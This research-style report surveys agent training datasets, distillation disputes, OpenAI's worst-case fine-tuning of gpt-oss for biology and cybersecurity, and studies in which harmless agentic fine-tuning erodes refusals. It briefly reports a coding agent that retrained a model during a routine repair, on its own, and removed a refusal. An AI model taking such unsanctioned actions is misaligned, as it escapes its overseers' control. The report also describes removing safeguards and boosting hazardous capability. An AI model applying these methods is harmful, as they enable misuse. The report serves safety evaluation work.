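After training on only 1,000 trajectories, the model scored 21.0 on TBLite, up from 13.7, but 19.0 on SWE-bench, down from 26.7, according to OpenThoughts' *OpenThinkerAgent-32B-SFT-1K*. The drop may not be real, because the paper reports each model's best score over several harnesses, and the untrained model's 26.7 may come from one that suited it better than Terminus 2. The smaller Qwen3-8B scored 13.7 in its best harness and 5.3 in Terminus 2.

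Having the teacher attempt the same tasks again was the simplest way to enlarge the dataset, but it stopped helping beyond 31,600 trajectories. As the dataset grew from there to 100,000, the SWE-bench score rose by three points and the Terminal-Bench score fell by two, both within the noise. Adding sources did not reliably help either. With 100,000 trajectories, the top four sources gave 45.3% on SWE-bench, the top eight 49.0% and the top 16 40.3%.

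Rewriting the questions restored growth. The Tezos source had only 997 different questions, so if it supplied a quarter of the data, the teacher would have attempted each one about 25 times. A language model therefore produced more than 21,000 versions by adding constraints or making the questions harder, though the underlying problems stayed the same. The same kind of rewriting had not helped at 10,000 trajectories, when questions were repeated much less.

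Raoof and colleagues credit the rewriting for the continued gains, but in the final dataset they also included more attempts at tasks that drew long answers from the small model GPT-5-nano. No experiment separates the effects of the two changes, and it is not obvious why new versions of cryptocurrency questions should help a model repair Python projects.

The team did not test datasets of millions of trajectories. The last tenfold increase in training data raised the Terminal-Bench score by 9.3 points. Another tenfold increase with the same gain would bring the model to about 35%, slightly above the score of its teacher, GLM-4.7, and student models rarely score much higher than their teachers.

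It is unclear how much compute the final training run used. The paper reports about five hours on 96 GPUs, or 480 GPU-hours, for the 32-billion-parameter model, but 30 hours on the same number of GPUs for the 8-billion-parameter model. The smaller model trained for seven epochs and the larger one for five, which is not enough to explain the difference, so at least one of the figures is probably wrong.

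### Nemotron-Terminal's half a million trajectories

The closest rival is Nemotron-Terminal, which NVIDIA built solely for terminal work. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes its dataset, which has two parts. For the first, the team took 226,313 existing problems in mathematics, programming and software repair, and told the teacher to solve them through a command line. For the second, language models generated 264,207 terminal tasks, some based on existing problems and others combining three to five basic skills, such as parsing a file and searching a graph.

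Earlier projects often built a separate container for each invented task, which takes many rounds of repair. Pi and colleagues prepared nine containers, one for each field, and reused them throughout. The teacher was DeepSeek's open-weight V3.2, which solves 38.2% of Terminal-Bench 2.0.

| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2.5% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% | 20.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.4% | 27.4% |

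Before training, the largest of the three models was no better than the middle one. After training, performance clearly improved with size, as it had with LIMI's data.

The team also tried removing failed attempts. Qwen3-8B scored 12.4% when trained on all the trajectories from the invented tasks, 6.7% when trained only on those the teacher had completed, and 5.1% when trained only on those that passed their tests. Pi and colleagues suggest that the student learns from failures what realistic errors look like and how to recover from them. However, filtering also reduced the amount of training data, and the strictest filter left only 83,448 trajectories, less than a third of the total. A fair test would have compared datasets of equal size.

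Even within Terminal-Bench, the gains were uneven. The 32-billion-parameter model went from solving none of the four model-training tasks to solving half of them on average. It still solved none of the four mathematics tasks, although a third of its training trajectories came from mathematics problems.

### How far narrow training transfers

Raoof and colleagues tested these and other fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-32B on seven benchmarks. They had set five aside until the recipe was final: Aider Polyglot (editing code in six languages), a sample of the Berkeley function-calling leaderboard, MedAgentBench (working with simulated patient records), GAIA (factual questions that take several steps) and FinanceAgent-Terminal (questions about company filings). The fifth column averages those five:

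| Model | Training | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Five held-out benchmarks | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinkerAgent | SFT, mixed tasks | 54.0 | 26.2 | 46.7 | 44.8 |
| Nemotron-Terminal | SFT, terminal tasks | 41.9 | 25.1 | 43.9 | 40.9 |
| SWE-Lego | SFT, software issues | 51.0 | 16.1 | 35.1 | 34.7 |
| SERA | SFT, software changes | 49.4 | 9.7 | 27.5 | 28.1 |
| SkyRL-Agent's SA-SWE | RL, software issues | 39.4 | 16.2 | 26.5 | 26.9 |
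| DeepSWE | RL, software issues | 42.2 | 4.9 | 27.9 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 29.1 | 7.5 | 24.6 | 22.8 |

RL on software issues raised the SWE-bench score by 10 points for SA-SWE and 13 for DeepSWE, but it raised the held-out average by only two or three. SA-SWE's overall average may also be too high, because its 16.2 on Terminal-Bench matches the score that its developers reported for an early version of the benchmark with different tasks.

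SERA shows the same pattern with SFT, gaining 20 points on SWE-bench and three on the held-out tasks. SWE-Lego also trained only on software issues, but its held-out average rose by more than ten points. So narrow training can transfer, but the paper does not explain why it transferred more with SWE-Lego than with SERA.

The most extreme specialist is OpenSWE-32B, which started from the older Qwen2.5-32B. Its developers report 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified, the highest figure for any model of this size in the paper. Raoof and colleagues could not reproduce that score and measured 44.0% on their sample of 100 issues. OpenSWE-32B scored 0.5% on function calling and zero on the GAIA and finance tasks.

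OpenThinkerAgent gained as much on the held-out benchmarks as on the two that had guided its design, about 22 points in each group, which is good evidence that it did not just learn those two tests. But the gains varied widely by task. Its score rose from 6.8 to 47.8 on the medical tasks and from 9.3 to 44.0 on the finance tasks, but only from 28.9 to 32.4 on code editing.

Some of the largest gains probably come from learning to operate a harness at all. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older model without this training, scored 37.4 on the medical tasks. Qwen3-32B scored much lower, probably because it often failed to issue usable commands rather than because it knew that much less about looking up patient records. If so, training likely brought out a skill it already had. Nemotron-Terminal, trained only on terminal tasks, scored highest on the medical benchmark, at 62.6. This result suggests that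 a command line is a fairly general tool, since an agent can use it to query a database or read a report as well as to edit code.

OpenThinkerAgent scores 26.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which means it finishes about 23 of the 89 tasks. This score is hardly better than Nemotron-Terminal's and far below those of current models. The untuned models that Alibaba had released by the time of the paper were also strong competition. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 42.7% over the same seven benchmarks, and Qwen3.5-27B averaged 57.8%, with 40.1% on Terminal-Bench. Someone who needs a broadly capable agent would do better to download the newer model than to repeat this training on the old one.

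Raoof and colleagues kept Qwen3 as the starting model so their experiments would remain comparable. They did not test whether the 100,000 trajectories would improve Qwen3.5, whose developers may already have trained it on similar data.

### RL works after a little SFT

The team also studied RL, though only with 8 billion parameters because of the cost. They compared five versions of Qwen3-8B in Terminus 2:

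| Training | SWE-bench sample | OpenThoughts-TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| RL only | 1.0 | 7.8 | 1.9 |
| SFT on SWE-smith tasks | 23.7 | 14.8 | 6.7 |
| SFT on 10,000 mixed trajectories | 24.3 | 15.6 | 7.9 |
| SFT on SWE-smith tasks, then RL | 35.7 | 16.0 | 13.5 |

RL alone left the 8-billion-parameter model almost useless, probably because the model solved tasks too rarely to learn from its attempts. After some SFT, it succeeded often enough to learn, and RL then added 12 points on the SWE-bench sample and almost seven on Terminal-Bench. The run made 48 updates in about 46 hours on 24 A100 GPUs, or about 1,100 GPU-hours. DeepSWE didn't need SFT because its larger starting model was already strong enough.

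The tasks that worked best for RL differed from those that worked best for SFT. The most successful of eight RL sources, pymethods2test, consists of programming-contest problems rewritten as single Python functions with automatic tests. A typical solution has about 20 lines, and the agent never has to navigate a large project. pymethods2test ranked 85th of 95 SFT sources. SWE-smith, which ranked first for SFT, brought no improvement in RL, perhaps because the model had already trained on those tasks.

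Raoof and colleagues link the success of pymethods2test to its difficulty. The model passed about half the time, so extra effort kept raising its reward. On SWE-bench, it made 41 tool calls per attempt after RL, up from 31, and corrected itself more often. It solved 18 issues that it had failed before and failed only one that it had solved. The same tendency eventually made training collapse, as the model reasoned at ever greater length until about 80% of its attempts ran out of time and the average reward fell from 0.51 to 0.13. The team used a version saved before the collapse.

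Over all seven benchmarks, SFT followed by RL averaged 27.9%, against 27.4% for SFT on the full 100,000 trajectories. Repeated RL runs differed by about two points, so this is a tie, though SFT followed by RL used far fewer teacher trajectories. The paper recommends starting RL from a lightly trained model, but it reports no RL run on the model trained with 100,000 trajectories for comparison. The team also did not try RL on the 32-billion-parameter model.

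### Whose output may train a model

All of these SFT projects depend on a teacher model, and developers of closed models restrict the use of their models as teachers. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) give users ownership of their output but forbid using it to develop competing models. OpenAI's agreement for business customers has the same ban, apart from what it calls a "Permitted Exception". Researchers have treated these terms differently. IBM and Salesforce kept OpenAI's output out of their function-calling data, while LIMI's 78 trajectories came from GPT-5.

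Training on another model's output is known as distillation, and it became a diplomatic dispute in 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If these were all steps in agent tasks, at 20 responses per trajectory, they would amount to 800,000 trajectories, eight times OpenThinkerAgent's training set. Anthropic also describes distillation as a legitimate method that leading labs routinely apply to their own models. It objects in this case because it does not permit use of Claude in China and its terms forbid this kind of collection. OpenAI made a similar allegation about DeepSeek to a US House committee, according to Just Security.

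The release of Kimi K3 in July revived the argument. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) describes a year's worth of unresolved policy questions arriving in one news cycle. In September, several US agencies issued a joint advisory about distillation by Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a common, neutral technique that US companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on the allegations (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

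There is little doubt that Chinese developers use American models' output to train their own. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents found increasingly sophisticated ways of doing this (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). How much of the Chinese models' ability comes from this training is still disputed.

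Developers have also turned to technical defences, especially to protect their models' reasoning. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic introduced preserved thinking, a feature that stops users from altering a conversation's history to draw out the model's reasoning. By mid-October, the US government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on its trade blacklist over distillation.

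These measures do little to stop a group like OpenThoughts-Agent, which got its best results from teacher models that anyone can download. American companies use such teachers too. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that NVIDIA again used DeepSeek-V3.2 to generate part of the terminal training data for this much larger model. If Anthropic's accusation is right, Claude may have indirectly influenced some of that data, though nobody has shown this.

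The restrictions could still affect the supply of better teachers. Every open-weight teacher in these experiments came from a Chinese lab. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. Models already downloaded would remain usable as teachers.

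## OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

The methods that make a model a better coding agent can also be used to make it more dangerous, and a developer can't withdraw an open-weight model after releasing it. In August 2025, before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous others could make it. It trained copies of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, a procedure it calls malicious fine-tuning. These copies scored below OpenAI's o3 on most tests. OpenAI kept them private and released gpt-oss with its ordinary safety training.

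### Why test a modified model

Developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated misuse risk by counting how often the model refused unsafe requests, which measures only the released version. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that a determined attacker can train the refusals away, and that people had already published "uncensored" versions of many open models. They therefore measured the most capable version they could make.

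They assumed an attacker with expertise in machine learning, good software for RL, the means to collect specialised data and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars. They also assumed that this attacker could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. At the $2 per GPU-hour that SERA's developers assumed, $1 million buys 500,000 hours, over 50 times what DeepSWE used. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 2.1 million GPU-hours for the original training run, which would cost about $4.2 million at the same price. That is within a seven-figure budget, so the barrier to training from scratch would have to be skill and data.

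OpenAI uses the results to apply its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks that includes a threshold called High. A model reaches the High threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. The framework also covers AI self-improvement, but the team left that out because gpt-oss was far from the threshold and a little more training was unlikely to change this.

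The team compared the trained models with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High, so a version of gpt-oss weaker than o3 should be below High too. The team also compared them with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, open-weight models that an attacker could already download.

### Refusals, browsing and training in biology

OpenAI's main biology results come from four tests. One has multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that textbooks leave out. Another asks for long written answers about biological threats. The other two ask the model to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure, using published procedures in one case and unpublished ones in the other. All scores are percentages:

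| Model | Tacit knowledge | Long answers | Published procedures | Unpublished procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b as released | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Browsing added | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Biology training added | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| o3, no refusals, with browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Best of the three open rivals | 74.6 | 76.8 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
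| Human experts | 63 | 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

The expert figure is the score that the top fifth of experts reached, except for the long answers, where OpenAI gives only an approximate expert score.

Removing refusals had by far the largest effect, but only on the test that required long answers. The released model scored zero on that test because it refused to answer. Once it complied, it scored 62.5, three times the expert level, so the released model already had the knowledge. On the other three tests it had rarely refused, and its scores rose only slightly or fell.

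Browsing added 4.2 points on average, mostly from gains in tacit knowledge. Biology training added only another 2.2 points, even though the team had collected expert data and built extra exercises for finding errors in procedures, the model's weakest area. Some of the tests have margins of error of several points, so the gain from this training on any one of them could be noise. In the terms used earlier for LIMI, the experiment mostly elicited skills gpt-oss already had rather than teaching it new ones.

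The fully trained model scored less than two points below o3 on the first two tests, and 11.0 and 6.5 points below it on the two about laboratory errors. Wallace and colleagues write that it beat o3 by a point on tacit knowledge, but their chart and the model card both show o3 ahead. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, ran four further tests with OpenAI, and the trained model's average score on them was about the same as o3's.

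The trained model scored about the same as the open-weight rivals on tacit knowledge and long answers, and higher on both error-finding tests. But the rivals had no browsing or extra training, and the team used only special prompts to get around their refusals. The fairer comparison is with the version of gpt-oss that had its refusals removed and nothing else added. It scored below the best rival on three of the four tests and about five points above it on the test of unpublished procedures.

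### Little gain in cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, the team trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, contest problems in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. It then tested the model on professional-level challenges kept out of training. The score rose by less than the margin of error and stayed three points below o3's. In simulated networks, where an agent has to chain many steps, every model including o3 scored zero without hints.

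Removing refusals and adding browsing, the two changes that had helped most in biology, made little difference here. The released model never refused these tasks. With browsing available, the trained model didn't try to use it in 74% of attempts, and it found something useful by browsing in only 4%. Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions and more elaborate ways of choosing the next step added at most four points.

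Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the model's general weaknesses as an agent. It mismanaged its time, made faulty tool calls and gave up on promising approaches too early. They conclude that gpt-oss had already received so much agent training that further practice on security tasks could add little. This explanation is plausible, but it means the result depends on skills that were improving quickly. DeepSWE, OpenThoughts-Agent and the other projects described earlier train these same skills, with no harmful purpose.

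### The argument for release

OpenAI's researchers say only that the results contributed to the decision to release the model. Spelled out, the argument needs roughly these premises:

1. Even after OpenAI's fine-tuning, gpt-oss-120b is below High in biology and cybersecurity.
2. The benchmarks track the abilities that matter for real harm.
3. Nobody else will get much more out of the model than OpenAI did.
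4. Attackers can already download models that are about as capable.
5. A model that is below High and adds little to what is available does more good than harm.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group accepted that the trained models were below High. Outsiders can't check this, because OpenAI has not published what would count as High. METR, an independent evaluation group, examined the method before release and describes its review in *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025). METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine, including more training data on faulty procedures. METR also asked for clear criteria. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It made one material edit at OpenAI's request, which it says did not affect its conclusions.

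The criteria matter because o3 was close to OpenAI's High threshold, according to METR. It scored above the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests at the time, all but the one on published procedures. In July 2025, OpenAI had also treated its next major product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Being weaker than o3 therefore put the fine-tuned model only narrowly below High, and that result depended heavily on its difficulty in finding laboratory errors.

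Such tests may overestimate or underestimate the risk of real harm. Most of the questions are harmless stand-ins for difficult steps, so a model could answer them well and still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory. A model that does badly could still help with a step that nobody tested.

The premise about other people's efforts is the least likely to hold over time. OpenAI's researchers probably had better software and more skill than most attackers, but their result is an upper limit on what others can do only if data, skill and methods stay roughly where they were in August 2025. They describe their data as small and incomplete and their harness as simple, and a better harness can raise scores without any training. Better teacher models have also appeared since then, and anyone can now train gpt-oss on their trajectories. METR also raises a possibility outside the scope of its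 review. A biology start-up might retrain the model extensively for legitimate work and publish the result, giving attackers a better starting point than they could make themselves.

OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology data in gpt-oss's original training, so an attacker might try to make the model more capable by restoring it. But gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without this reduction, which suggests that restoring the data would bring no quick gain. OpenAI did not test this directly by training gpt-oss on the missing data.

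The limit will probably fail eventually, but by then few attackers may want gpt-oss. The much smaller Qwen 3.8 27B, from 2026, is already a far better coding agent. A serious attacker would start from Qwen, and a test of gpt-oss can't show how dangerous Qwen could become.

### How each release can justify the next

The comparison with existing open-weight models supports a marginal-risk argument that a release does little harm if attackers could already get a model about as good. This argument is reasonable for any single release, because OpenAI could not have made attackers much weaker by withholding gpt-oss if Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking were equally useful to them.

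It works badly as a rule for every developer. Suppose that each may release a model up to d points better than the best one already available. If the best open model starts at c₀, then after n releases the limit is

cₙ = c₀ + n · d

With d = 3, ten releases can raise the level by 30 points even if none is a significant advance on the one before. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk, which OpenAI does through its High threshold. The threshold restrains OpenAI, but a competitor without one can still raise the level for everyone, and withholding a similar model then protects nobody.

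The outcome can also depend on timing. When OpenAI began its tests, the main open-weight rival to gpt-oss was DeepSeek R1-0528. SecureBio found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally stronger than R1-0528, which had received no extra training. After Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through the work, OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. The new models strengthened the case for releasing gpt-oss without making it any safer.

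Because the team did not fine-tune the rival models, it probably understated what they could do. This makes the added risk from gpt-oss look larger than it was, so the omission doesn't undermine the decision. But the absolute risk remains unknown, since nobody had measured the worst case for the baseline models.

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* argues that the decision to release a model should depend on its absolute level of capability. It argues that at some levels, release would lead to deaths but still do more good than harm, for example by helping safety research, and that at higher levels the harm would outweigh the good. People who accept this can still disagree about the level at which that happens. Comparing a model with o3 doesn't settle the question, because a downloaded model with the same score is more dangerous than o3, whose users OpenAI can monitor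 and cut off.

### What $36 can do

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite extreme from an attacker with a seven-figure budget. They limited themselves to eight H100 GPU-hours, worth less than $36, with no help from stronger models or outside experts. They tested an agent that used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model from 2024, on 36 capture-the-flag challenges written for high-school students.

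The agent initially solved 58% of the challenges on a single attempt. Within the budget, the best method raised this by more than 40% in relative terms, to at least 81%, or about 29 challenges instead of 21. The largest gain came from methods used while the agent runs, such as repeated attempts, rather than from fine-tuning. But fine-tuning on only 33 of the model's own successful attempts at practice challenges, compared with LIMI's 78 trajectories, also raised its score on the test challenges.

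Several differences between the two studies explain why OpenAI gained almost nothing from far more expensive training. The high-school challenges are much easier than the professional ones, and Qwen2.5-Coder had much less prior agent training than gpt-oss, so it had more room to improve. Wei and colleagues also measure improvement from a single-attempt baseline, and their largest gains count a challenge as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. OpenAI's scores allowed 12 attempts per challenge, so its baseline already included much of that gain.

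Repeated attempts help only when failure has no consequences. An attacker can keep trying on a copy of a program, but a live system may lock the account or alert its owner. With only one attempt, the gains were smaller. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They consider that many attempts feasible for a well-funded attacker working offline, but a deterrent to attacking live targets.

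The small study therefore weakens one interpretation of OpenAI's result without refuting the result itself. Evaluators who fine-tune the model and then run it in a basic harness can miss improvements that need no training. Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep raising the number of attempts and steps until the score stops improving, which OpenAI did for some of its tests.

### No known repeat on a 2026 model

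In November 2026, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* called worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before any open-weight release. No developer or institute is known to have published a test like OpenAI's on an open-weight model released in 2026, though some may have run one privately.

The nearest equivalent is the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, which tests 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. As a worst case, it includes two models with their guardrails removed. Each prompt was a single question with no follow-up, so the center treats its figures as lower bounds. The center did not train any model to be more capable, so the study covers at most the first of OpenAI's three effects, the removal of refusals.

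That effect may be larger in newer models. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues compared Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 405 billion parameters with and without their safeguards. Removing the safeguards exposed more dangerous capability in larger models. If the same holds for the much stronger models of 2026, the refusal rate at release is an even poorer guide to the worst case than it was for gpt-oss.

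A repeat would also need a different point of comparison. In 2025, OpenAI could argue that a model weaker than o3 was below the High threshold, because o3 was among the best closed models and OpenAI had judged it to be below that threshold. By April 2026, SecureBio had found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 outscored all the human experts on its question-and-answer tests. An open-weight model could be weaker than GPT-5.5 and still be well above any reasonable threshold for release.

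## When training for tasks weakens refusals

OpenAI removed gpt-oss's refusals on purpose. Refusals can also weaken when a developer trains a model on harmless tasks only to make it a better agent, because the training data usually shows a model acting on every request. In at least one experiment, a coding agent retrained a model during a routine repair, without any developer involved, and a refusal disappeared.

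### More harmful tasks completed after harmless training

Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned three open-weight models: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Z.ai's GLM-4 9B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. They trained one version of each on recorded web navigation and another on CodeActInstruct, a dataset in which an agent solves problems by writing and running code. Both datasets consist of ordinary tasks, and they trained these models for only one pass through the data. They also trained two closed models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on the code data.

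To test the web agents' safety, the researchers built WebDojo, a set of seven mock websites that include a shop, a forum and a file-sharing service. They used 63 harmful tasks, such as buying illegal drugs, none of which needs more than four steps. The code agents faced 2,085 harmful tasks from an existing benchmark, RedCode-Exec, such as deleting the file that lists a computer's user accounts. The table shows percentages before and after fine-tuning:

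| Agent | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 2.4 → 22.4 | 23.8 → 61.9 | 31.7 → 7.9 |
| GLM-4 9B, web | 5.5 → 17.0 | 27.0 → 54.0 | 3.2 → 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, web | 3.0 → 7.3 | 14.3 → 57.1 | 3.2 → 12.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 71.8 → 71.8 | 43.4 → 66.1 | 15.2 → 2.6 |
| GLM-4 9B, code | 22.6 → 72.6 | 63.3 → 72.4 | 13.7 → 1.5 |
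| Qwen2.5 7B, code | 70.2 → 85.5 | 58.3 → 86.0 | 6.0 → 3.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41.1 → 70.2 | 30.1 → 42.0 | 40.1 → 37.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.8 → 83.9 | 50.2 → 77.8 | 19.9 → 3.2 |

All eight agents completed more harmful tasks after training. An agent may refuse less often, or it may have become better at everything it attempts, including harmful tasks. The completion rates don't separate these two explanations.

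On the web tasks, greater ability increased harmful completions more than the loss of refusals did. GLM-4 and Qwen2.5 each refused only two of the 63 harmful tasks before training, but they usually failed at the rest. Qwen2.5 completed 9 of the 61 harmful tasks it did not refuse before training, and 36 of 55 afterwards. Llama's refusals fell from 20 to 5, but its success rate on the tasks it did not refuse also rose, from 35% to 67%. It completed 24 more harmful tasks after training; had its success rate stayed at 35%, the drop in refusals would have added only about five. The web agents' prompt may also have kept refusals low even before training, since it told them to try their best not to reject the user's demand.

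The code agents give better evidence of weakened refusals. All five refused less often after training, and four ended with refusal rates below 4%. GPT-4o-mini kept most of its refusals while improving greatly at the harmless tasks, so training doesn't always cause a large loss of refusals.

The exact size of the effect is uncertain. In another comparison in the paper, what appears to be the same fine-tuned Llama web agent completed 76.2% of harmful tasks and refused none. WebDojo detects refusals by looking for phrases such as "I can't", so an agent that simply stopped would not count as refusing. The open-weight models were also small and had far less agent training than those of 2026.

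### How learning to act can crowd out refusing

Whether a model refuses depends heavily on the first few words of its response. Before fine-tuning, all of Llama's refusals on WebDojo began with "I cannot", and 86% of those on RedCode-Exec began with "I can't". Demonstrations of completed tasks begin with an action or a plan for one, so SFT makes such openings more likely. The data also contains no harmful requests that would teach the model when to keep refusing.

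A simplified calculation shows why a developer might not notice. The odds between two possible first tokens depend on the difference between the scores s that the model gives them:

p(refuse) / p(act) = exp(s_refuse − s_act)

Suppose training shifts this difference by 3 in favor of acting, whatever the request. The odds of a refusal then fall by a factor of e³, or about 20. A model that refused 75% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones before training would now refuse 13% of the harmful requests and 0.05% of the harmless ones. A developer who tests only harmless tasks would notice only that the agent had become slightly more helpful.

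A model could learn to act only on requests that resemble its training data, but the change can also spread further. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) trains a model to answer harmless requests that it at first refused, and examines when the model then complies with harmful requests too.

The fine-tuned agents still seem to detect harm. Hahm and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, with positive scores indicating harm. Its score for the fine-tuned Llama was 6.1 when averaged over the whole text of a harmful web task, but −4.9 at the last token before the response. *DataShield* (2026) similarly finds that harmless fine-tuning in general leaves a model's perception of harm intact and makes the model more compliant overall.

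One of Hahm and colleagues' own tests complicates this explanation. When they pushed Llama's activations in the classifier's "harmful" direction, refusals of harmful tasks rose from 6% to 96%, but refusals of harmless tasks also rose, from 0% to 98%. That direction may therefore correspond to refusing in general more than to recognizing harm.

APIGen's examples of when not to make a call don't fill this gap. In every one, the model should refrain because a function or value is missing, so the examples don't teach it to decline a harmful request that it has the tools to carry out.

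### Putting the refusals back

If a response's first words strongly affect whether the model refuses, a developer can supply those words to encourage refusals. Hahm and colleagues first made the fine-tuned Llama begin every response with "I can't". It then refused every harmful web task, but its success rate on harmless web tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. On harmful code tasks, its refusal rate rose only from 2.6% to 11.1%.

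One proposed remedy, Prefix Injection Guard (PING), searches for a sentence to place at the start of the agent's responses. For the web agents, GPT-4o wrote five candidates in each of 20 rounds. The software tested each candidate on seven harmless and seven harmful tasks. A candidate scored well if the agent refused the harmful tasks but not the harmless ones, and the best candidates served as examples for the next round. The winning sentence for Llama describes the model as an AI committed to ethical standards that helps with constructive tasks and refuses harmful ones.

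PING raised refusals of harmful tasks by an average of 68 percentage points for the web agents and 45 for the code agents, and lowered success on harmless tasks by about two points. With PING, Llama's web agent refused 79% of harmful tasks and completed 10%. When the added sentence came at the end of the user's request instead, the agent refused only 14% and completed 59%.

The code agents remained less safe. With PING, Llama refused 36% of the harmful code tasks and Qwen2.5 refused 30%. Adding WildGuard, a separate model that screens requests and responses, raised Llama's refusal rate only to 39%.

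PING also leaves the weights unchanged. It can protect a service from its users as long as the operator keeps the sentence in place, but anyone who downloads the fine-tuned model can run it without that sentence. For open-weight models, a remedy applied during training would be more useful. *RefusalGuard* (2026) tests one such method. Ordinary LoRA training on school mathematics substantially weakened the safety of two small models, though less than training on harmful data did. The proposed method preserved safety much better, and the models still did well at mathematics. The paper's evidence comes from mathematics, so it is not yet known whether the method works for long agent trajectories.

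Training less may help too. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models trained on insecure code learned the task before they began to misbehave on unrelated questions, so stopping early avoided much of the misbehavior. For GPT-4o, a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misbehavior and kept 97.7% of the task performance. But insecure code is flawed data, and Hahm and colleagues' open-weight models lost refusals after a single pass through harmless data.

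### Other experiments in 2026

The closest test on function-calling data is in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026). The researchers trained models on several sets of agent data, including ToolACE, the ordinary function-calling dataset described earlier. All the trained models did worse, by similar amounts, on tests of dangerous knowledge, gender bias, toxic language and truthfulness, while their general knowledge did not suffer. None of those four tests measures whether an agent refuses a harmful task. Tests of the models' conduct as agents showed clear differences between datasets, so a general safety score is a poor substitute for testing the agent itself.

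In the same experiment, the researchers told a model to include harmful actions when it generated one of the datasets. Even after they filtered out those actions, models trained on the remaining data still showed misaligned behavior, a problem that a developer would struggle to detect by reading the data. When nobody had asked for harmful actions, the amount of misalignment still depended on which model had generated the data. The choice of model to generate the data may therefore affect the trained model's safety as well as its skill.

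An agent can also become more dangerous without any change to its weights. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026), agents used a bank of reusable procedures and revised it with feedback from harmless tasks. Over 100 steps, their performance on such tasks rose by 9.6 points on average, and they carried out more unsafe actions when given harmful requests. This supports the view that much of the danger in Hahm and colleagues' web results came from greater ability, since a better procedure for uploading files works equally well for stolen files.

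*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) provides the main evidence that safety can survive training for tasks. The study used four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. For example, a careless agent asked to free as much disk space as possible might delete important files. Another model scores each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness.

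Plaut expected helpfulness training to make safe models unsafe, but the models were not safe to begin with. All 19 open-weight models in the study tended to act at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Plaut therefore trained the four models for safety first and then for helpfulness, and calculated how much of the safety gain survived:

persistence = (S_both − S_help) / (S_safe − S_help)

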